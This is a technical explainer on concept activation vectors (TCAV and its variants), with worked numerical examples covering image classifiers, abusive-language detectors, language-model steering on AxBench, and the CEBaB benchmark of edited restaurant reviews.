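Suppose the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 1.5). Along the mean difference, the sensitivity is 1 × 1 + 1.5 × 0 = 1, which is exactly how much stripes raise the logit. Along the classifier's separating direction, it is 0.78 − 0.94, about −0.16. If the gradient is the same for every zebra, the TCAV score is 1 with the mean difference and 0 with the separating direction. The classifier detects stripes better because it corrects for brightness, but the same correction gives the sensitivity the wrong sign.

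Pahde and colleagues' solution is to reverse the prediction. Instead of predicting the concept label t from the activations a, they predict the activations from the label:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

For a yes-or-no label, this pattern-based CAV points along the difference between the mean activations of examples with and without the concept. Pahde and colleagues tested it on pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept, so the change in activations gave the true direction. Across all three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, another image-classification model, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than CAVs taken from classifiers. The classifiers were better at detecting whether the concept was present, so the researchers recommend classifiers for detection and pattern-based CAVs for measuring sensitivity.

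They also tested whether better CAVs help to correct a model. They trained networks to detect skin cancer from pictures, some of which had a timestamp that revealed the answer, then retrained them with a penalty for sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the relevance in a heatmap fell from 62% to 26% with a pattern-based CAV, but only to between 54% and 60% with classifier-based CAVs. Results were less clear for ResNet-18. With the pattern-based CAV, its accuracy rose from 54% to 73% on pictures with a timestamp but fell from 84% to 76% on clean pictures.

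Another experiment used drawings of birds in which a single body part determined the class, so the TCAV score for that part should have been far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs reached the maximum distance from 0.5 in all three networks tested, while the classifiers' CAVs did so in only one. However, scores of 0 and 1 count equally as successes, and irrelevant concepts can also produce such extreme scores, as the previous section described.

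Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend mean differences, but because the resulting CAVs vary least, for the same computing time, when the analyst draws new random pictures. A stable CAV can still point in the wrong direction, though. The two also report that different ways of computing CAVs gave very similar vectors, which seems to conflict with Pahde and colleagues' results.

Part of the explanation may be that many classifiers, including ridge regression, penalise large weights. In the example with stripes and brightness, ridge regression gives an arrow proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8), where λ is the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty pulls the arrow towards the mean difference. The sensitivity is negative when λ is below 0.2 and positive when it is above, so this routine setting can determine whether stripes seem to count for or against a zebra.

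### Concepts that occur together

A mean difference averages out variation that is unrelated to the concept, but includes anything that tends to accompany the concept. If the striped pictures were also brighter on average than the others, the mean difference would contain brightness as well as stripes.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this problem in networks trained on photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes. Pattern-based CAVs for attributes that often appeared together, such as "beard" and "mustache", pointed in similar directions. The researchers' remedy is to fit all the CAVs at once and penalise similarities between them. If C is a matrix with one CAV of length 1 per row, CCᵀ lists all the cosine similarities, and the quantity to minimise is

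L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well the concept vectors fit their own concepts. I is the table of similarities the vectors would have if they were all at right angles to each other, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The double bars mean squaring the differences between the two tables and adding them up. The analyst sets α, the weight of the penalty.

With moderate values of α, the concept vectors were almost exactly at right angles to each other and still detected their concepts about as well on average. Results varied by concept, though. For example, detection of "pale skin" improved, while detection of "young" got worse. With a large α, detection got much worse overall.

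To test whether the adjusted directions acted on one concept at a time, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. When they removed the original timestamp direction from the activations, the network became slightly better on pictures with timestamps but much worse on clean ones. When they removed the adjusted direction instead, it did well on both. In another demonstration, adding the original "necktie" direction to an image generator's activations also produced moustaches and glasses. The adjusted direction avoided this in the examples shown.

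Those results show that separating CAVs can make edits more precise, but not that the adjusted CAVs match the directions the network uses. If the network's directions for two concepts are 60 degrees apart, any two CAVs at right angles must deviate from them by at least 30 degrees in total, so the penalty separates the CAVs by making at least one of them less accurate.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that such fixes each treat one symptom of an underlying mistake, which is to examine concepts one by one. Its method, ICON, considers all the concepts together and divides up the variance of a layer's activations. Each concept gets the share it explains given the other concepts and the correct answer, and ICON reports the remainder as unexplained. When several concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the strongest contributor.

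In one experiment, a skin-cancer network learned from data in which a microscope mark often accompanied melanoma. It was then examined with pictures in which the mark and a timestamp tended to appear together. The network had never seen a timestamp in training, so it couldn't have learned to rely on one. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1% of the total importance. Covariance-based CAVs, which Pahde and colleagues recommend, gave it about 9%. Classic CAVs gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the test pictures.

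ICON was also the most accurate of eight methods on the inner layers of simulated networks with known answers, but its errors were considerable. On a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement), it scored 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. Its rule for shared variance is a choice rather than something learned from the network, so the weaker of two correlated concepts may get too little credit when the network uses both. The share of variance a concept explains also does not measure its influence on the output. ICON found the microscope mark in the early layers of a network that later filtered it out, so an analyst has to follow a concept through to the final layers.

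### What a right angle means

A more basic problem with using cosine similarity to measure entanglement is that it can change when the network's outputs don't. In many networks, doubling a unit's activation and halving the weights that later layers apply to it leaves every output unchanged. Suppose the vectors for two concepts are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Rescaling the first unit this way turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the concepts now look entangled.

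This question also arises for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode high-level concepts as directions in their activation space. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, Park and colleagues formalized the hypothesis in 2023 using counterfactuals, asking what changes when only one concept does. They also introduced the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that accounts for which concepts can vary independently.

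*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates one of Park and colleagues' conditions for a concept's direction d. Let ℓ be the vector a language model computes for a text, and let z be another attribute of the next word that can vary independently of the concept. Then moving any distance α along d must leave the probability of z unchanged:

Pr(z | ℓ + αd) = Pr(z | ℓ)

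This defines "carries no other concept" by the effect on the output, so it does not depend on how the activations are scaled. The condition is demanding because a classifier's accuracy cannot establish it and an analyst would have to check every other attribute.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), another survey, follows Barez and colleagues in treating the linear representation hypothesis as an approximation that holds for many concepts but not all. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For instance, someone who treats the network with the doubled activation as unchanged cannot also regard a cosine similarity of 0 as a fact about its concepts.

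Even if every concept has a direction, a layer may not have room for all of them at right angles to one another. A layer with 1,000 activations has room for only 1,000 such directions. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more concepts than this by letting their directions overlap. For example, three concepts can have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. An input that contains only one of them, at strength 1, then has a component of −0.5 along each of the other two directions. A network can tolerate this interference if the concepts rarely occur together.

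Superposition limits what Erogullari and colleagues' penalty can achieve. They assume that a layer has many more activations than there are concepts, which is true for their 40 attributes. But the network may encode thousands of other features, and the adjusted vectors can still overlap with those.

### Regions instead of directions

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, drop the single direction. They point out that a classifier needs to separate its classes, but doesn't need to separate the classes that share a concept from those that don't. Suppose the activations of tigers cluster around (1, 1), zebras around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). A line can divide any of these animals from the other three, but no line divides the striped animals from the plain ones. The mean difference doesn't give a direction either, because the striped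 and plain animals both average (0, 0).

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region, which can consist of separate patches. They use a kernel, a function κ that is larger the closer two points are. For a point a in activation space, the density of the concept is

ρ(a) = average of κ(a, p) over the examples p with the concept − average of κ(a, n) over the examples n without it

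The density is positive near tigers and zebras and negative near lions and cows. In practice, the researchers fit a non-linear classifier that draws a similar boundary without comparing each new point with every example. They replace the TCAV score with the TCAR score, which is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region. For stripes, this score would be 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows.

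The four clusters show that a concept can be well organised without a dividing plane, but not how often this happens. With more than two activations, a plane can split four clusters into any two groups unless the clusters are arranged unusually. Nicolson and colleagues' linear classifiers also recognised stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer of ResNet-50 they tested. Regions are more useful when a plane exists but stripes on a tiger and stripes on a zebra move the activations in different directions.

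Crabbé and van der Schaar report that TCAR scores agree better than TCAV scores with people's labels of which concepts go with which classes. This tests whether the method finds the concept, but not whether the network uses it. The TCAR score doesn't use gradients or the network's output. In the earlier experiment with coloured bars, a region for "red" could contain every red bar and give a class of only red bars a score of 1, even though colour had almost no effect on the network's answers.

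## Concept vectors in text models: detecting abusive language

Websites use classifiers to find abusive posts, but new events bring new kinds of abuse. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) asked whether classifiers trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic could recognise the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They adapted TCAV to text to find which kinds of abuse each classifier responded to, then used a variant of the method to choose new training data.

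### Explicit and implicit abuse

The researchers counted an abusive tweet as explicit if it contained profanity, an insult or rudeness that a reader could recognise as abusive without knowing about the pandemic. They counted all other abusive tweets, such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus", as implicit. They labelled tweets from two pandemic-era datasets this way by hand. Explicit tweets made up 85% of the abusive tweets in COVID-HATE, but only 8% of those in the part of East Asian Prejudice that they annotated.

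All three classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. One was trained on Wikipedia comments, one on general tweets from before the pandemic and one on the East Asian Prejudice dataset. The Wikipedia classifier caught 78% of the abusive tweets in the COVID-HATE dataset but only 21% of those in East Asian Prejudice.

For each concept, the researchers chose 100 example tweets by hand. RoBERTa adds a special token to the start of every text, and the classifier computes its logit from that token's 768 activations. The researchers averaged these activations over five randomly chosen examples to get one CAV,

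v = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5

and repeated this 1,000 times. They had first tried training linear classifiers to separate the examples from random tweets, as in the original TCAV. The results depended so heavily on which random tweets they drew that they could not reproduce them. Their average is also different from the mean difference of the previous section. They subtract nothing, so the CAV includes whatever tweets in general have in common.

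They computed the conceptual sensitivity in the usual way, but for 2,000 random tweets instead of tweets from the abusive class. The TCAV score therefore measures how often moving a random tweet towards the concept raises the logit for "abusive".

### What the classifiers responded to

Each number below is the average TCAV score over the 1,000 CAVs for a concept.

| Training data | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse (East Asian Prejudice) | Implicit abuse (COVID-HATE) | General hate | COVID-19, no hate |
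|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| General tweets | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| East Asian Prejudice | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores fit the classifiers' performance. The two older classifiers responded to explicit abuse but hardly to implicit abuse, while the one trained on East Asian Prejudice responded to both. The scores for COVID-19 suggest that the topic alone did not make a tweet look abusive. However, there was no similar control for non-abusive swearing, so the "explicit abuse" concept may partly represent swear words.

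Nejadgholi and colleagues interpret the scores of 0.19 and 0.32 as a lack of sensitivity, because a t-test found no significant difference from a "concept" made of random tweets. This is puzzling because the random tweets scored 0, and the 1,000 scores behind the 0.32 have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the standard error of their average is only about 0.014.

The standard deviations also show that most of the CAVs behind the score of 0.75 must have scored close to 0 or 1. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.41, and the maximum for numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.75 is 0.43, reached only when every number is exactly 0 or 1. About three quarters of the groups of five tweets therefore produced a CAV that raised the logit of nearly every tweet, and the rest produced one that raised the logit of almost none, so 0.75 is not the share of tweets with a positive sensitivity.

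As with the image classifiers, such extreme scores suggest that the last step of the classifier is close to linear. If the logit for a tweet with activations r is w · r + b, the sensitivity is

S = w · v = (average logit of the five example tweets) − b

In that case, the CAV scores 1 if the classifier gives its five examples a high enough average logit and 0 otherwise. The researchers also found that the choice of input tweets made little difference, which fits this reading. If this reading is right, a low score for implicit abuse mainly shows that the classifier doesn't recognise the examples as abusive, which the analyst could have learned by running the classifier on those 100 tweets.

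### Using the scores to choose training data

The next step was to update the Wikipedia classifier. Labelling tweets takes time, so it helps to choose those the classifier would learn most from. A common approach is to pick the ones it is least confident about. The researchers expected examples of implicit abuse to be more useful than examples of explicit abuse, which the classifier already recognised.

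To find it, they defined a "degree of explicitness". They averaged the activations of a new tweet with those of two known examples of explicit abuse:

v = (r₁ + r₂ + r_new) / 3

They repeated this with different pairs of examples and defined the tweet's degree of explicitness as the average TCAV score of the resulting CAVs. An explicitly abusive tweet should leave the score near 1, while a different kind of tweet should lower it.

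On tweets already known to be abusive, this measure separated explicit from implicit abuse better than the classifier's confidence did. The researchers then added the tweets from the East Asian Prejudice dataset with the lowest degree of explicitness, with their labels, to the Wikipedia training data. They compared the results using the F1 score, which combines the share of abusive tweets a classifier detects with the share of flagged tweets that are abusive (1 is perfect).

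| Added training data | F1 on East Asian Prejudice | F1 on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 tweets with the lowest degree of explicitness | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 tweets with the lowest confidence | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 tweets | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Choosing tweets by explicitness worked better than using all of them, and the classifier did no worse at its old task. The advantage may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the researchers used the same test set to pick the best amount of added data for each method. With 5,000 added tweets, the two methods were about equally good at detecting the new abuse.

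It's less clear that the measure detects explicitness. The training tweets with a low degree of explicitness were the ones the classifier labelled non-abusive, correctly or not, and those with a high degree were the ones it labelled abusive. A linear last step makes this unavoidable. For example, if b is 0 and the two known examples have logits of 3 and 2, a new tweet makes the sensitivity negative only if its logit is below −5. The method may therefore have worked by finding tweets that the classifier confidently labelled non-abusive, including some that were implicitly abusive. Sorting the tweets by logit might have selected almost the same ones, but the researchers did not include that comparison.

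### Which token, and which examples?

Texts vary in length, unlike pictures of a fixed size, and a language model computes a separate list of activations for each token (a word or part of a word). The analyst therefore has to use one token's activations or combine those of several.

RoBERTa's special token is a natural place to take activations from, because the classifier computes its output from that token. Models that write text often have no such token. They process text from left to right, so a token's activations contain nothing about the words after it. The last token's activations can reflect the whole text, but they also contain information about what to write next.

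Another option is to score every token along the CAV and take the average or the highest score. If one word in a 40-word review scores 4 for "complains about price" and the others score 0, the average is 0.1. The maximum is 4, but maximums tend to be higher in longer texts, which have more chances of containing a high score by accident.

The example texts are a bigger problem. Suppose an analyst collects 100 restaurant reviews that complain about price and 100 that don't. Steakhouses are the subject of 90 of the complaints and 10 of the other reviews. In the chosen layer, a price complaint adds 2 to the first activation and a steakhouse adds 3 to the second. The average activations are (2, 2.7) for the complaints and (0, 0.3) for the rest, so the mean difference is (2, 2.4).

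To test this vector, the analyst multiplies it with each review's activations and sets a threshold of 5.6, halfway between the two groups' averages:

| Review | Score along the vector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price complaint, steakhouse | 4 + 7.2 = 11.2 | complaint |
| Price complaint, other restaurant | 4 + 0 = 4 | no complaint |
| No complaint, steakhouse | 0 + 7.2 = 7.2 | complaint |
| No complaint, other restaurant | 0 | no complaint |

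The vector classifies about 90% of the reviews correctly, but it does so by detecting steakhouses. On a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds, it would be right only half the time.

Now suppose the gradient of the "negative review" logit is (1, −1). A price complaint raises the logit by 2. But the sensitivity along the analyst's vector is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 for every review, so the TCAV score is 0 and price complaints seem to make a negative rating less likely. If both groups had contained the same share of steakhouse reviews, the mean difference would have been (2, 0), and the sensitivity would have been 2 and the score 1.

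Examples matched by topic can still differ in other ways, as price complaints may be longer than other reviews or contain more numbers. Building the examples in pairs can control for more of these differences. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) had a language model answer each of 100 questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to express the concept. Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, though their length and style can still differ.

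### Sentiment and identity

Short templates give the analyst even more control. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) studied how a toxicity classifier uses sentiment. They filled the sentence "They are ___." with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The examples had almost the same length, grammar and topic, so the five sets differed in little besides sentiment.

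For the label "toxicity", very negative adjectives had a TCAV score of 0.87 and negative ones 0.47. Neutral and positive adjectives scored 0, so the sentence structure itself did not produce the higher scores.

The researchers also added the sentences to random tweets and measured the change in the predicted probability of toxicity. This check is useful because a TCAV sensitivity describes a tiny step in activation space, which may not correspond to any text. A photograph can become very slightly more striped, but no sentence is a thousandth of the way from "They are fine" to "They are terrible". The results agreed with those from TCAV. Very negative sentences raised the probability by 0.22 on average and negative ones by 0.12, while the rest had almost no effect.

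The two measures gave different results for a set that mixed very negative and very positive adjectives. Adding those sentences raised the probability by 0.11, but the TCAV score was only 0.01. Nejadgholi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because TCAV gave a low score to a set of examples with no coherent meaning. However, the very negative half of the set still raised the probability, and averaging its activations with those of the positive half hid the effect. An analyst who accidentally collected such a mixed set could wrongly conclude that the concept does not affect the classifier.

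The researchers then replaced "They" with group names. An unbiased classifier should have given roughly the same pattern of scores for each group. For "Gay people", "Black people" and "Muslims", however, toxicity scores remained high even with very positive adjectives. For "Disabled people", the classifier did not respond even to very negative adjectives. Every example in a set contained the same group's name, so the CAV represented the name as well as the sentiment, just as the price vector represented steakhouses. Here the researchers wanted that effect and could measure it by comparing sets that differed only in the name. They tested only one sentence structure, so the pattern might differ in others.

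### Negation and context

"You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting" contains the same insult as "Muslims are disgusting" but condemns it. A classifier that responds to the insult alone will treat both as abuse. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) tested three abuse classifiers on 140 hateful sentences and 140 that denounced such hate. Over a wide range of thresholds, all three labelled most sentences of both kinds as abusive. The classifier trained on the TweetEval dataset was the worst at telling the two kinds apart.

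The researchers wanted to detect this fault without having to write test sentences. The ordinary TCAV score wasn't enough, because for the concept "describing a protected group with negative emotion words" it was 1 for both the TweetEval classifier and one trained on the Jigsaw dataset, even though the Jigsaw classifier took context into account better. They therefore also measured the size of the sensitivities by dividing the sum of the positive ones by the number of inputs. For the five zebra photographs in the TCAV section, this would be (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.4) / 5 = 0.4.

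On this measure, the TweetEval classifier scored 0.15, compared with 0.01 for random concepts. The Jigsaw classifier scored 0.04, about the same as its 0.05 for random concepts. The new measure thus picked out the classifier that most ignored context, but three classifiers are too few to show that it would do so reliably. Sensitivities also scale with a model's logits, so doubling the logits doubles the sensitivities without changing the model's decisions. Comparing scores with those for random concepts only partly solves this, because the random scores varied a lot. The researchers had gone back to training linear classifiers for these CAVs, and the ordinary TCAV scores for random concepts averaged between 0.5 and 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

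None of these measures can show how a classifier handles a particular negated sentence. That requires editing the text and comparing the outputs, as the next section describes.

### Information the model doesn't use

A low TCAV score for implicit abuse may mean that the classifier's activations lack information about implicit abuse, or that they contain this information but it doesn't affect the output. In the experiments described earlier, Ravichander and colleagues found that networks store information their task doesn't require. In one of their artificial tasks, the networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the irrelevant property was a "c" inserted at random positions in half the strings. Probes detected the "c" less accurately in smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information they don't need.

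Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing information. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model, and then removed the direction it used. If w is a direction of length 1, removing it from the activations a gives

a′ = a − (a · w) w

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The researchers trained another classifier on what was left, removed its direction, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well the model could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

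| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (noun, verb and so on) | 92% | 94% | 62% | 90% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical role | 76% | 94% | 7% | 12% |

Part of speech clearly mattered to the predictions. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information made no difference to the predictions. Across the six properties tested, how well a probe could detect a property was not significantly related to how much removing it hurt the predictions.

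The method is limited for grammatical role, because removing this property meant removing 738 of the 768 directions, and removing that many at random was almost as damaging. The experiment also covered only the last layer, so BERT may use information about where phrases start in earlier layers. Removal only prevents linear classifiers from detecting a property, so later layers of a network might still use it in other ways.

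### Days of the week

Some concepts may need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another.

A circular arrangement is a problem for a single concept vector. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43), so the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). No single vector therefore represents "one day later". A linear classifier can still separate Monday from the other six days, so a CAV for "Monday" would pass an accuracy test, but it would represent only part of how the model organises the days.

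Not everything with two dimensions counts as a single two-dimensional concept. Latitude and longitude are two numbers, but an analyst can study each on its own. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that are statistically independent,

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

or, roughly, into parts that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog. The circle of days is irreducible. Rotating it doesn't help, because one coordinate of a point on a circle always restricts what the other can be.

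To find such features, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The networks learn this list without concept labels. The researchers grouped similar directions and looked at the shapes each group formed. They also intervened on the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use the circles to calculate with days and months.

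The exact shape is still in dispute. In ordinary text, the activations for weekdays can also fall between the seven points. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether this is movement around the circle or a shift caused by the preceding words. It takes tens of thousands of excerpts that end in a weekday and replaces that word with each of the seven days, changing nothing else. As its title indicates, it argues against the ring, but spokes that point in different directions also need more than one dimension.

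### AxBench: 500 concepts

The studies so far each tested a handful of concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It tested how well each method recognises a concept in a text (detection) and how well it makes the model write about the concept when answering an unrelated instruction (steering).

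The methods used 72 example texts with each concept and 72 without it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, and the Gemma model being tested wrote those without it. The test set also included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

The researchers measured detection by the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. For steering, they asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that fails completely on one of them gets 0. The averages across the four layers were:

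| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Mean difference | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | not tested |

Simple concept vectors detected concepts as well as any other method but were poor at steering. The linear probe matched the mean difference at detection but steered less than half as well. This fits Pahde and colleagues' finding that the best direction for recognising a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. A single vector can steer much better if it is trained to, as in ReFT-r1, though ReFT-r1 was still far behind prompting on the larger model.

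The detection scores should be interpreted with some caution. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.91, so many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary. The example sets also had a version of the steakhouse problem, because texts with a mathematical concept were responses to mathematical instructions, while those without it were responses to instructions of all kinds. Different models also wrote the two sets, so a vector could partly represent GPT-4o-mini's style.

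The sparse autoencoders may have done badly partly because of their labels. The 500 concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of the autoencoders' directions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions are often shallow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that sparse autoencoders could come close to LoRA on AxBench when the researchers used examples of each concept to select and label the directions. This is a partial defence of sparse autoencoders, but using examples gives up some of the advantage of learning directions without labels.

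Steering scores can also vary a lot between experiments. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.91 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, using the same 500 concepts and judge as AxBench, which reported 0.64. That difference is larger than the gap between LoRA and prompting on this model in AxBench, so scores from separate experiments can't be compared directly.

The strength of steering matters too. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept using half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks do not test whether a method remains reliable at one fixed setting, which is how a finished product would normally use it.

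## Checking concept explanations against edited restaurant reviews

An analyst can test whether a model's rating of a restaurant review depends on the comments about food by rewriting those comments and comparing the ratings. *CEBaB* uses thousands of reviews that people edited in this way to test whether TCAV and other methods can predict, without using the edited text, how a model's output will change.

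### One review in several versions

The dataset starts with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the OpenTable website. Crowdworkers rewrote each review to meet a given goal, such as making the service good, while keeping everything else the same. Each goal was to make the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means the review no longer gives an opinion about that aspect. In a simplified example, the original is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Making the food negative gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and making it unknown gives "Excellent decor, but rude waiter".

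The dataset contains 15,089 texts, including the edits. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most workers chose the label the editor had aimed for. Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and their labels differ for only one aspect. Researchers still use the reviews to test models that predict ratings from concepts, for example in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026).

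Readers' ratings show how much each aspect matters to them. Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise.

### The causal effect of a concept

Let f(x) be the model's output for a review x, and x′ the same review after an edit to one concept. The individual causal concept effect is

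ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)

and the causal concept effect is the average of this difference over all pairs with the same change, such as food from positive to negative. An explanation method receives x but not x′ and has to estimate the difference. The error is the distance between its estimate and the actual effect. If an edit to the food lowers the predicted rating from 4.2 to 3.1 stars, the effect is −1.1. An explanation that gives −0.4 has the right sign but an error of 0.7.

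A correct explanation gives the concept's effect on the model's prediction, which can differ from its effect on people's ratings. When BERT was trained to predict the ratings, changing the service from negative to positive raised its prediction by 1.42 stars, while the same change raised people's ratings by 0.98. An explanation of the model that gave 0.98 would therefore be wrong, even though it matches the readers' ratings.

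In the benchmark, the output is a list of five probabilities, one for each star rating. The ratings of 4.2 and 3.1 could be the averages of these probabilities:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After the edit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Effect | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The researchers measured the error in three ways. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it compares only the directions of the two lists. The norm difference compares only their lengths, and Euclidean distance depends on both. The effect in the table has a length of 0.62. An explanation that halves every number in the effect has a cosine distance of 0 and an error of 0.31 on the other two measures. An explanation that reverses every sign has a norm difference of 0, but a cosine distance of 2, the maximum, and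 a Euclidean distance of 1.23. An explanation of five zeros has a norm difference and a Euclidean distance of 0.62.

### Turning explanations into predictions

The methods compute different things, so the researchers had to adapt most of them to predict changes in the five probabilities. For TCAV, they mapped the raw sensitivities, one per star rating, to the range from −1 to 1. Each CAV came from a linear classifier that separated reviews with a positive or negative opinion about an aspect from reviews with no opinion about it.

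ConceptSHAP uses the same CAVs but divides the credit for an output among the concepts. Suppose the only concepts are food and service, and the probability of five stars is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with food alone, 0.4 with service alone and 0.9 with both. Food adds 0.3 by itself and 0.5 when service is already present, so its credit is the average, 0.4. The original method divides up a model's accuracy, but the researchers used the model's class probabilities instead.

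Two other methods remove a concept and measure how the output changes. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, repeatedly removes directions associated with the concept. CausaLM trains a second version of the language model to hide the concept from a classifier while preserving information about the aspect most correlated with that concept. Both methods suit only edits that make an aspect unknown, not edits that change the food from good to bad.

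The researchers compared these methods with three simpler ones that never look inside the model:

- CONEXP subtracts the model's average output for reviews with bad food from its average for reviews with good food.
- S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label.
- The approximate counterfactual is another real review with the labels that the edited review should have. If the goal is to make the waiter in the lobster review friendly, any review with good food, ambiance and service and no opinion about noise will do.

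### How the methods ranked

These are the errors for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is better. The random-guess error is the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Approximate counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
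| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

Replacing the edited review with a review of a different restaurant worked better than most of the established methods. INLP predicted the direction of the effect about as well, but not for every model. Its cosine distance for GPT-2 was 1.00. TCAV predicted the direction no better than chance, and ConceptSHAP did worse.

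S-Learner and the approximate counterfactual received the goal of the edit and a classifier's predictions of the review's aspect labels, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM received neither. This advantage can't fully explain TCAV's result, since INLP did well on direction for BERT without the extra information.

### Is the test fair to TCAV?

TCAV's cosine distance was between 0.99 and 1.02 in all 12 combinations of model and rating scale. The way TCAV was adapted may explain this. Reviews that praise the food and reviews that criticize it are on the same side of the classifier's boundary, so a step along the CAV leads from no opinion about the food to some opinion. The method also computes the same sensitivities for a review whatever the goal of the edit.

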